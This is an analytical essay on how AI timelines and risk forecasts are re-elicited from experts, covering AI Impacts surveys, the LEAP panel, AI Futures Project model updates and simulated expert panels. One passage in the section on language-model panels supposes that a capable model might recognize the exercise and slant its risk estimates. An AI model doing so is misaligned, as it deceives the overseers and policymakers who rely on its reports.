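If people followed Bayes' rule, supposing that something is true would change their other probabilities as much as learning it. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Updating* with questions about the 1992 US presidential election. Some students saw on a website whether Bill Clinton had won one state, then gave the probability of the same outcome in a second state. Others only supposed the outcome in the first state, and a third group heard nothing about it. The average answers were 0.64 after learning, 0.53 after supposing and 0.51 with no information, so supposing had almost no effect. The students who had learned the first result were also more accurate.

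In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023) separated two possible causes of such differences: thinking about information that has not arrived, and comparing several possible outcomes at once. They report that both mattered and that people treated hypothetical signals as less informative than real ones.

This evidence suggests that conditional answers should understate how much experts will change their estimates, but the biosecurity answers seem to have overstated it. One plausible reason is that the meaning of an AI capability is less fixed than that of a state's election result. Someone who learns that AI has passed a test also learns how the test worked and what has happened since, and may decide that passing it matters less than they expected. Because the errors go in both directions, there is no standard factor for converting a conditional answer into what the expert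 would say now.

How open the condition is to interpretation therefore matters a great deal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on computer-based problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. By that measure, a condition such as "AI substantially helps novices with biology" is met, but the laboratory trial found no significant help. The models available in the trial included o3, which had matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test.

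Stating the condition as a trial result brings it closer to the harm. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The main condition is that AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. This is hard to check. The difference in the 2025 trial was −1.4 points, but the confidence interval extends to a gain of almost 11 points if the true rate without AI is assumed to be 6.6%. The tasks were also easier than making influenza, so the trial neither meets the condition nor quite rules it out.

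Trial results go out of date quickly too. A co-author writing for METR (2026) reports that four new frontier models came out while this trial was running, and proposes repeating such trials about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks over trials for SaferAI's curves because a trial's evidence applies to particular models and soon becomes obsolete. A new benchmark score shows how far along the curve AI has moved, and a trial of the same models can show whether the curve is in the right place. For the virology test, the 2025 trial is a reason to lower the curve around o3's score, but it provides little evidence about the part that later models have reached.

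## Asking the experts again

Moving SaferAI's curve to fit a trial means guessing what the experts would say now. Re-elicitation avoids that guess by asking for the same judgment again at a later date, which can make the forecast much more accurate. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of beating the human benchmark on Atari video games by late 2033. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecasting AI Progress* that researchers surveyed in 2019 put that date at 2024. DeepMind's Agent57 reached the benchmark in March 2020, so the 2016 forecast was more than 13 years too late and the 2019 forecast about four.

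A user who had switched to the newer date would have done much better. But the two dates don't show that any researcher changed their mind. Most of the people who answered the 2019 survey had not taken part in the 2016 one. The question also changed between the surveys, from when a well-funded lab could reach the milestone to when someone would reach it and make it public.

### Replacing the old number

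A second round of elicitation gives the forecaster newer judgments based on later evidence, and their age is now counted from when that round took place. The forecaster has to update the whole distribution, not only its median. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the year with a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, but the year with a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. A model that combined the new median with the old 10% date would match neither survey.

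When a later survey finds a shorter wait for a milestone, part of the difference is the time that passed between the surveys. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the timeline to HLMI as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed since the 2016 survey, so the forecast date moved only about two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059. The later journal version gives 2060, a change of one year.

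The two surveys' answers also have to be combined in the same way. The 2016 answers give 2061 when averaged year by year, as AI Impacts does, and 2058 when combined by taking the median of each parameter of the fitted curves, as Zhang and colleagues prefer. Their new sample in 2019 gave 2060. The fair comparison is with 2058, so the forecast moved two years later. Comparing it with 2061 would make it seem to have moved one year earlier.

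### Four causes of a difference

Once the dates and methods match, a difference between two rounds can have four causes, apart from chance.

| Cause | Example | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Changed beliefs | A researcher tries a new model and moves HLMI from 2060 to 2045 | Ask the same people the same question |
| Different people | The second survey invites authors from more conferences | Compare only the groups invited both times |
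| Different wording | One round asks for years, the other for probabilities | Assign both versions at random within a round |
| Different milestone | "Every task" becomes "90% of economically relevant tasks" | Ask about both milestones in one round |

Only changed beliefs give new information about AI. The other three can each move a median by decades, and they often occur together. AI Impacts' survey gave a median of 2047 for HLMI, and AI Digest's survey about 2025 gave 2030. Treating them as successive rounds would suggest a shift of 17 years, but much of it could come from the difference in respondents.

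Zhang and colleagues asked about 18 narrower milestones from the 2016 survey, such as writing a bestselling novel, but they asked when each would be publicly achieved rather than when it would be feasible. Public achievement is a harder standard, so the new question should have produced later dates. Instead, the dates were earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones, by almost 25 years for the novel. Zhang and colleagues take the earlier dates as certain evidence that researchers' beliefs had changed. The harder standard can't explain the earlier dates, but the new sample might, so "certain" is a little too strong.

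### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions, and published results for three of those rounds. The question on full automation of labor is about every occupation instead of every task.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Conferences and journals | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
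| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2024 results, which AI Impacts described as "coming soon" in October 2025, do not appear to be out as of early December 2026, so the 2047 median is the latest published figure in this series. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a more recent survey, in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

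The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is too large to attribute to chance. Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents who had given years for fixed probabilities, and a difference that size would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times (p = 0.0001). The change in the forecast for full automation would arise by chance about once in 200 times (p = 0.0052).

The wider invitation list doesn't explain the change in forecasts either. The 2022 survey went to authors at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. But 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at the original two, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

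Non-response is harder to dismiss. Only 17% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2022 took the survey, and 15% in 2023. In the later round, women answered at about two thirds of the overall rate, and people who took their first degree in Asia at 84% of it. The latter group expects HLMI sooner, so a fully representative sample might have given a date before 2047. A bias that is equally strong in both rounds cancels out when they are compared, but the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys could have changed who wanted to answer. AI Impacts paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which makes a large change less likely but doesn't rule it out.

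Wording has a big effect within each round. In 2023, the two versions of the question produced waits of 17 and 34 years. AI Impacts splits its respondents evenly between the two versions every time, so the mix can't have caused the shift between rounds. Even the 34-year wait is shorter than the 37 years given by the whole 2022 sample.

That leaves changed beliefs as the most likely main cause. But the move in the median date is an unreliable measure of how much they changed, because the probability curve is so flat. A gamma curve through the 2022 survey's 10% and 50% points gives about a 35% chance of HLMI by 2047, so a rise of 15 percentage points was enough to move the median 13 years. The curve for full automation is flatter still, which makes its 48-year move even less reliable. On the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the forecast date moved only one year earlier on average.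 It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11.

The comparison with 2016 is less clear. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier and the date for full automation moved 28 years later, although the two milestones sound almost the same. By 2023, the HLMI date was 14 years earlier than in the 2016 survey, but the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks from that survey had moved later. This is partly because some of the forecast years had passed, which also moved the 10% date for HLMI later. For example, the 2016 respondents expected AI to beat the best human players at Angry Birds by about 2020, a date that respondents in 2023 could no longer forecast.

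### A median that moves when nobody does

An invented example shows how the choice of design affects the result. Seven researchers each have a fixed opinion about the year a milestone will arrive.

| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 | 2060 | 2070 | 2080 | 2090 |

The first survey happens to reach experts A, B, D, E and G, whose median forecast is 2060. A year later, the organizers can draw a new sample and get A, B, C, D and F, or they can write to the original five again and get no reply from E and G.

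| Comparison | First median | Second median | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sample each time | 2060 | 2045 | 15 years earlier |
| Panel, everyone who answered each round | 2060 | 2040 | 20 years earlier |
| Panel, only people who answered both | 2040 | 2040 | None |

Only the matched comparison measures change correctly. It gets the level wrong, because the three people who stayed have a median of 2040, while the seven researchers have a median of 2060. A forecaster who wants a new model input needs the level, so a well-matched panel can be a worse source for that number even though it is better evidence of a trend.

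Larger samples fix the problem in the first row of that table, where chance alone determined who answered, but not the one in the second row, where the people with late forecasts dropped out. A matched median can also miss real changes in opinion. If A moved from 2035 to 2030 and D from 2060 to 2050, two of the three forecasts would be earlier, but the median would still be 2040.

### Returning to the people who answered in 2016

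Zhang and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to ask the same people an AI timelines question twice. They wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and received 84 replies. After exclusions, they could match 49 people to their earlier answers. They gave these people the original definition of HLMI and the same version of the question as before, then compared the two sets of answers.

Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years. With 49 people, this 14-year shift was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence of any change.

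The new sample from the same study gave a date of 2060, compared with 2058 earlier, but these respondents were forecasting a different and easier milestone. This was *human*-level machine intelligence, at which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. If beliefs had stayed the same, an easier milestone should have produced an earlier date. The slightly later date fits the panel's drift toward later dates, though this may be a coincidence, since the respondents had also changed and neither difference was significant. Even so, the 2060 date is poor evidence that opinions about the original milestone hadn't changed. AI Impacts cites the reworded questions as a reason much of this survey's data isn't directly comparable with its own.

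The study also shows how drop-out can distort a panel. Only 14% of the 2016 respondents ended up in the matched group, and their 2016 forecast was 2062, compared with 2058 for all respondents. Comparing all the 2016 respondents with the 49 who returned would therefore give a shift of 18 years instead of 14. People who took their first degree in Asia tend to give earlier dates, and they made up 29% of those who did not reply but only 14% of those who did, which could account for some of the four-year difference. When Zhang and colleagues looked at several characteristics together, none significantly predicted who would reply, though a sample this small could easily hide a moderate effect.

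Matching removes those four years from the comparison, but it can't show how the missing people's forecasts would have changed. If researchers who had become much more optimistic were too busy to answer a survey, the panel's forecasts would move later while those of the field as a whole did not.

A panel does have a statistical advantage that makes up for some of its small size. Let σ be the spread of opinion among *n* people, and let r be the correlation between a person's first and second answers. For an average, the standard error of the change is then:

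- σ × √(2/n) with a new sample each time
- σ × √(2(1 − r)/n) with the same people

If r is 0.8, a panel of 49 measures change as precisely as two separate samples of 245 each. The panel is more precise because it removes the effect of disagreement between people, which is large in AI forecasting. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes 51% of the total variation in experts' forecasts in the first three LEAP surveys to differences between forecasters, and the rest to each forecaster's own uncertainty. If people's answers about distant events are unstable, r is low and most of the panel's advantage disappears.

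For a second panel in 2022, AI Impacts invited everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey to answer the same questions again. Its account of the 2022 survey describes this design but reports no results from it.

### LEAP's first repeated question

LEAP began in June 2025 with a much larger group. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and wrote explanations of their forecasts. Not everyone answers every survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts and 58 superforecasters.

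A panel surveyed every month updates each forecast less often than that, because most surveys contain new questions. LEAP first repeated a question in its eighth survey, in spring 2026. The ninth survey covered major risks. The tenth covered possible benefits, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

The repeated question is how much AI will have affected society by 2040, rated on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists divide 100% probability among the levels, and their expected level is found by multiplying each level by its probability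 and adding the results. A panelist who puts 20% on level 7, 50% on level 8 and 30% on level 9 has an expected level of 8.1.

The Forecasting Research Institute matched the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave twice, nine months apart. It also reports how the public's answers changed.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
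| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people answered the same question both times, so differences in respondents, wording or milestones can't explain these changes. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed roughly half of the gap between the two groups.

The averages make opinion look more uniform than it was. Of the participants, 74% ended within one level of their first estimate of AI's impact, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. If everyone in the last two groups had moved by two levels, together they would have added only 0.08 to the average. The rest of the increase must have come from small upward moves among the 74%, or from the large rises being bigger than the large falls.

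An expected level doesn't show how a person spread their probability across the levels. Someone certain of level 8 and someone split evenly between levels 7 and 9 both score 8.0, but they disagree about whether AI could matter as much as agriculture. The institute therefore also reports the level each person thought most likely. The share of matched experts who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%, which seems a much bigger change than the +0.20 in expected level. But this measure can exaggerate small changes, because a person who moves from 36% on level 7 and 34% on level 8 to 34% and 36% counts as a complete switch. The average expert's probability of level 9 or above rose from 32% in the first survey to 35% in the eighth. Those two figures include everyone who answered each survey, so changes in who took part may have contributed to the rise.

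None of these numbers can go into a timelines model as a change in years, because panelists estimated how large the impact will be in a fixed year, 2040. A panelist might move from 7.8 to 8.0 because they now expect AGI in 2038 instead of 2045, or because they expect companies to adopt AI faster, with no change in their AGI date. The scale also has no natural unit, yet averaging treats the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from agriculture to the rise of humans.

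The experts' conditional median of 2050 for AGI comes from the same survey. No earlier LEAP survey had asked for this estimate, so it is a baseline for later comparison and doesn't yet show whether the panel's timelines are getting shorter.

### Anchoring on an earlier answer

People asked for an estimate a second time may start from their first answer and adjust too little. Such anchoring would make a panel's answers understate how much its members' views had changed. LEAP's 74% could reflect stable opinions, anchoring or both.

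No study seems to have measured how strongly AI forecasters anchor on their own earlier answers. The nearest evidence is Parry and colleagues' survey about the laboratory trial, in which 30 of the 65 people who answered twice did not change their estimate of outbreak risk. Some of them had good reason not to change it, since the trial was small and only indirectly relevant to the risk. Anchoring would have produced the same pattern, and the survey had no comparison group to distinguish between the two explanations.

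Drawing a new sample only partly avoids the problem. New respondents have no earlier answers of their own, but AI Impacts' invitations link to its past surveys, so some may have seen the last published median before answering.

Hiding people's earlier answers from them can also add noise. Someone who can't remember whether they said 30% or 45% may give a different number the second time without having changed their mind, and some of LEAP's large moves in both directions may be noise of this kind. A panel's organizers could measure the effect by showing a randomly chosen half of the members their previous answers. If that half changed their answers less than the other half did, the difference would show how much seeing an old answer makes people stay close to it, but not which half's answers were more accurate.

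## When experts are asked again and what it costs

The projects that have repeated their AI timelines estimates have waited anywhere from under three months to six years before doing so.

| Project | Surveys or updates | Wait before the same judgment came up again |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | Six years, then 15 months, then about a year |
| LEAP | Roughly monthly since June 2025 | Nine months for the first repeated question |
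| AI Futures Project | 31 December 2025; 2 April, 16 August and 10 November 2026 | 3 months, 4½ months, just under 3 months |

AI Impacts now seems to survey experts every year, but the 2024 results are still unpublished, so the newest public HLMI figure is more than three years old.

How long forecasters can wait before asking experts again depends on how fast AI is changing. METR estimated in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow 1.8-fold in three months, almost sixfold in nine months and tenfold in a year. This supports RAND's warning that annual assessment may be too slow.

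In April, the AI Futures Project announced a tentative plan to publish quarterly updates. The second-quarter update came out halfway through the third quarter. The team had been busy finishing a policy scenario and a post on regulation, and according to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the changes to the model also took time to build and document.

### What changed in each update

A forecast date can change because of new data, new parameter values (the numbers that go into the model), a new model structure or a new milestone. Most of the project's updates combined several of these changes.

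| Update | Data | Parameter values | Structure | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80% time horizons grew more slowly than expected | Slower growth in computing power and staff | New model of how AI speeds up AI research | Automated coder replaces superhuman coder |
| April 2026 | METR's revised tasks and three newly tested models | Faster doubling time; lower threshold for Kokotajlo | Same | Same |
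| August 2026 | Coding uplift and company revenue | Small changes | Uplift and revenue join time horizons as ways to date the automated coder | Same, but assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down |
| November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic | August values, filtered | Same, plus several simple extrapolations | Superhuman AI researcher |

The December update moved the date furthest. With Lifland's median inputs, the simpler of the two *AI 2027* models predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicted one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a weaker effect of AI on research before the milestone. Another year comes from slower growth in computing power and staff, and another from including the computing power that experiments need, which the old model left out. The last year comes from other parameter values. Only 0.6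 of a year reflects slower benchmark progress than Lifland expected.

The forecasters had mostly changed their model rather than observed a slowdown in AI. Readers could easily have missed this in news coverage such as the Guardian's article "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In January, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed that article among several with substantial errors.

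For April, the project published enough detail to separate the effects of two of the changes. This involves changing one of the old inputs and recalculating, then restoring it and changing the other. The full model can't be recalculated by hand, so the table applies Kokotajlo's old and new values to a simple extrapolation of time horizons. It starts from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, counts 2,000 working hours to a year and keeps the doubling time constant.

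| Doubling time | Horizon needed for the automated coder | Months until it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months (old) | 3 years (old) | 66 |
| 4 months (new) | 3 years (old) | 48 |
| 5.5 months (old) | 1 year (new) | 57 |
| 4 months (new) | 1 year (new) | 42 |

The faster doubling time alone saves 18 months and the lower threshold alone saves 9, but together they save 24 instead of 27. The combined saving is smaller because the lower threshold removes doublings that would have taken only 4 months each at the faster rate. How many months the forecaster attributes to each change therefore depends on which one is made first. Averaging the two orders gives about 17 months for the doubling time and 7½ for the threshold.

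Kokotajlo's published median moved by less than this, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The full model assumes that later doublings get easier and that AI speeds up research, so there were fewer months to cut from its forecast. To isolate the effect of changing the model's structure, a forecaster would run the old inputs through both versions.

An update may not renew every input. In August, the model's figures for growth in computing power and staff still dated from December, even though Halstead had since come to expect more investment in AI. Someone who dates the whole forecast to August will date those inputs eight months too late.

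The November update changed the headline milestone to a superhuman AI researcher, an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, according to Lifland and colleagues. The new date is 2027, so the median moved at least a year earlier in under three months. Comparing the new date with Kokotajlo's May 2028 date for the automated coder would understate the change, because the automated coder is an easier milestone.

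They reached part of this result by keeping the August model and its parameter distributions but discarding the simulated futures that didn't match METR's evidence, which they interpreted as AI making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In the remaining simulations, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the date later, because it implied slower growth between the two months.

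Filtering is quick and needs no new judgments about parameters, but here it would leave few simulations. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's August simulations had reached that speed-up by November, so the new date would depend on combinations of inputs that Kokotajlo had considered unlikely. Such a surprising observation may also mean that the model's structure is wrong, which filtering can't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

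### Two older revisions

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI changed in a similar mixture of ways over a longer interval. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050, based on the computation needed to train a system comparable to the human brain. In August 2022, Cotra moved the median to about 2040. The expected wait therefore fell by about 12 years, from 30 to 18. Two of those years had passed between the forecasts, and the other ten or so came from moving the median earlier.

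New evidence accounts for only part of the remaining ten years. Cotra had seen AI continue to improve as developers scaled it up, but had also begun to picture a more specific and somewhat lower bar for "transformative". A lower bar would have brought the date forward even if AI had made no progress since 2020. No scheduled event would have warned anyone using the 2050 median in July 2022 that Cotra was about to move it a decade earlier.

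Tom Davidson's later model of AI takeoff originally put AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that the same model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Because the model's structure stayed the same, the shift of roughly a decade can be attributed to the inputs.

### Fixed dates and triggers

A fixed schedule alone can be a poor guide to when to update a forecast. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) dates METR's report to 5 November, five days before the AI Futures Project responded. An update published on schedule at the end of September would have missed the report and gone out of date within six weeks.

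*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed how often to update risk models. They didn't agree on a frequency, but most thought that important changes in the evidence should prompt an update and that a fixed schedule wasn't enough by itself. Possible triggers included the release of a much stronger model, a new evaluation result and the failure of a core assumption. With only a fixed schedule, maintainers may update too rarely when AI is moving fast and waste effort when nothing has changed.

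To help catch assumptions that fail, the workshop participants suggested recording the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them and how confident the modelers are in them. Forecasters can also write down in advance which developments would prompt an update. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would point to shorter timelines, and that twofold growth or less would point to longer ones. Kokotajlo also planned to re-estimate the model's parameters, and perhaps rebuild the model around coding uplift, once a reliable uplift trend existed. The August update did much of this, though the uplift trend it used was still rough.

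The main weakness of triggers is that they select for surprises. People who answer just after a dramatic result may overreact, as some respondents to the survey about 2025 may have done after OpenAI announced o3. A series made only of such answers would also miss the quiet months between surprises. Asking on fixed dates avoids this and catches gradual changes that never make the news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, argues that people should have made many of November's revisions months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was moving.

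A trigger can also lead forecasters to revise more of a forecast than the new evidence supports. In the same update, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. The next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at everything, may depend on collecting data in other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence about that. METR's finding justified a new estimate of the current speed-up, but it was a weaker reason to revise estimates of what happens after AI research is automated. This is a good reason to connect each trigger to particular inputs.

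The measurement behind a trigger may be uncertain too. METR's main estimate was that benchmark scores at Anthropic had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI, as METR guessed, gives the 1.7 used for filtering:

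1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Starting from 1.1 instead gives less than 1.1, and the August forecast would hardly have needed revising.

If a forecaster tracks ten independent quantities and asks the experts again whenever one leaves its 90% range, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one will do so even when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Using 99% ranges reduces these false alarms to about 10%, but delays the response to real changes. METR's 1.7 would have been above a 90% range in Kokotajlo's August forecast, but might not have been above a 99% range.

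The sensible compromise is to ask the same experts a few core questions on fixed dates, so that their answers can be compared over time. Between those dates, forecasters would ask again about individual inputs when a trigger occurs, to keep the forecast usable.

### Which input to renew first

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long dealt with a similar problem in seismic hazard studies, in which experts judge how strongly the ground might shake at a reactor site. Under its guidance, analysts review the data, models and methods that have appeared since a study was done and consider whether they would change the calculated hazard enough to matter. They then keep, refine or replace the study based on that review, rather than retiring it at a fixed age.

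Seismic hazard hardly changes in ten years, so an assessment of it goes out of date mainly because scientists learn more. AI capabilities themselves also change, so AI forecasters would need to hold such reviews far more often. But they can use the same test and check how much the forecast would move if each input changed by a plausible amount. With Kokotajlo's values, the uplift formula gives a wait of 21 months. The wait falls to 15 months if the doubling time is 3.5 months instead of 5, falls to 16 if the current uplift is 3x instead of 2x, and rises to 25 if the threshold is 32x instead of 20x.

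For now, the forecaster should renew the estimate of the doubling time first, though it is only slightly more important than the estimate of current uplift. An error of 1.5 months in the doubling time now moves the forecast date by more than six months, but that effect shrinks as fewer doublings remain. Misjudging the excess uplift by a factor of two always moves the date by one doubling, or five months. The two errors have equal effects when 3.3 doublings remain, which is when uplift reaches about 2.9x. On Kokotajlo's numbers, that happens around the start of January 2027, and from then on the forecaster should renew the estimate of current uplift first.

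In the time horizon version of the forecast, the threshold would be the first judgment to ask experts about again, because Lifland's range for it spans more than five years of progress. New measurements of current AI systems can't narrow that range much, which is one reason the project looked for a method with a clearer threshold.

A single good survey can update the estimate of current uplift, but estimating a growth rate takes two comparable surveys that aren't too close together. Suppose the excess uplift doubles every five months and each survey measures it with a typical error of 25%. If the surveys are five months apart, the estimated doubling time will typically fall between 3.4 and 9.2 months. If they are ten months apart, the range narrows to between 4.1 and 6.5 months. Forecasters who survey monthly to keep the uplift estimate current therefore still need to compare surveys much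 more than a month apart to estimate the growth rate.

Some checks don't require experts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, they had raised their estimate to about 75% based on newer data. Kokotajlo calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace and in early 2028 at 60%. A check like this shows whether a forecast is running early or late, but not which input is responsible.

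### What a new round costs

Expert elicitation is slow even when it goes well. Jackson and colleagues note that it usually needs an experienced facilitator, and that few people know both the field at risk and AI well enough to give meaningful estimates. One risk model can take SaferAI up to a month of part-time work. Updating its nine cybersecurity scenarios one after another could take up to nine months, by which time the first would need updating again.

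Large panels take less of each person's time but more time overall. The 277 experts who answered LEAP's second survey spent about 44 minutes each, or roughly 200 hours in total. That excludes time spent by the organizers, the superforecasters and the public. Adding a few repeated questions to an already planned survey takes much less work than running a separate one.

The effort also depends on how many estimates the model requires. If its inputs tend to be wrong together, the experts should also estimate the relationship between each pair, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten for five inputs to 45 for ten. The seven gaps in the *AI 2027* model have 21 pairs, and Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a single correlation of 0.7 for all of them. Jackson and colleagues treat this effort as a practical argument for models with few parameters. The uplift formula has only three, so updating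 its estimates takes little effort.

### Panels simulated by language models

A cheaper alternative to asking experts again is to have a language model play them. The organizers assign it several expert roles, give it the background material that people would get, and collect an estimate from each role. They can also copy the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read one another's reasoning and answer again. A simulated panel can finish in minutes and be repeated as often as the organizers like.

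SaferAI used such panels to extend its estimates to scenarios that its human experts hadn't covered. In related work on cybersecurity risks, Otter Quarks of SaferAI and colleagues found that the simulated estimates were consistent with one another and moved in plausible directions. Jackson and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the estimates are accurate.

*Scalable Delphi* tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. The panels estimated AI models' scores on cybersecurity benchmarks, and their estimates correlated strongly with the real scores. The paper also compared the panels with human experts. In one case, the simulated panel agreed with a human panel more closely than two human panels agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it also shows how uncertain the human benchmark is.

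Estimates can correlate strongly with the true values and still be far off. Suppose the true chances of success for three steps of an attack are 10%, 20% and 40%, and a simulated panel gives 20%, 40% and 80%. The two sets of numbers correlate perfectly, but each of the panel's estimates is twice the true chance. If all three steps must succeed, the panel's estimate for the whole attack is eight times too high. The panel could still help to rank the steps by difficulty, but its overall estimate would be useless for deciding whether a risk exceeds a limit.

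Better tests of accuracy are hard to arrange. A resolved forecasting question is a fair test only if the language model's training data ended before the answer came out. For catastrophic risks, there may never be an answer. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Jackson and colleagues describe AutoElicit, a method in which language models supply starting estimates for statistical models, but it was tested on structured tasks such as clinical classification. Another study found that language models favored situations well represented in their training data and that different models gave inconsistent answers.

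Using a language model to estimate AI risk is also circular, because the model is the same kind of system whose risk is in question. A model that misjudges what AI can do will carry that mistake into its forecast. A more capable one might recognize the purpose of the exercise and slant its answers. Having one model play ten roles doesn't help much, since the roles probably share the same mistakes. Policymakers may also be less willing to act on simulated estimates than on those of human experts, even when the simulated ones are as accurate.

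Repeating a panel simulated by a language model doesn't necessarily make the estimate more current. If the organizers run the same model with the same background material in June and December, the December answer reflects no evidence from the months between. It may even repeat old surveys of human experts from the training data. To update the estimate, the organizers have to supply recent evidence or use a more recently trained model. If they change the model, they should also run the old one on the new material so they can tell whether the evidence or the model changed the estimate.

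For now, simulated panels are better suited to helping decide when to consult human experts than to replacing them. An organization could run a panel after each major AI release and ask human experts about the inputs that changed most, rather than all of them. It should also ask them about a few randomly chosen inputs that the panel left unchanged, to check for changes the panel missed.

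## How the date of an input is recorded and disclosed

A forecaster who updates only some inputs combines estimates from different dates in one forecast. Readers can tell how old each estimate is only if someone recorded and published its date. Some AI forecasters record the exact date of changes, while others have had to reconstruct their past forecasts from old posts and memory.

### Dated versions on one web page

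The web page for the *AI 2027* timelines forecast is unusually well labeled. Lifland and Jurkovic date each result in its summary table to April or May 2025 and mark later edits where they occur. One note records that, four days after publication, the upper end of Lifland's range changed from 2050 to after 2050. Notes from December 2025 add a disclaimer about the role of intuitive judgment and explain the speed-up bug next to the calculation it affected.

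The table still mixes dates, because only Lifland produced new results in May. It gives these median years for the superhuman coder:

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon model, April 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Time horizon model, May 2025 | 2029 | – | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | 2030 | – | – |
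| Overall forecast, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The newest benchmarks-and-gaps figures from Lifland and FutureSearch differ by two years, but Lifland's is from May and FutureSearch's is from April. Their April figures differ by four years. FutureSearch gave no new figure in May, so the table can't show whether the disagreement shrank.

In the last row, Lifland's overall forecast of 2030 dates from before the model changed. It included an allowance for factors outside the model, and its match with the model's May result, also 2030, does not mean that Lifland had dropped that allowance. The AI Futures Project's later history of its own forecasts shows Lifland's median for AGI moving from 2031 to 2033 in July, partly because of the corrections to the model.

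The authors did not announce the May version when they posted it. A pseudonymous critic, titotal, found it while reviewing the model and pointed out that its dates were years later than those in the scenario. Lifland apologized for the quiet update and promised an announcement. He added that the new versions still put the chance of a superhuman coder arriving by the end of 2027 at roughly 25% to 40%. Kokotajlo and the other team members, he said, had not yet reviewed the new versions in depth or changed their own views, so for a while the newest numbers on the team's web page represented only one person. Dated notes help people who open a page after a change, but they would not have alerted someone who had read this one in April.

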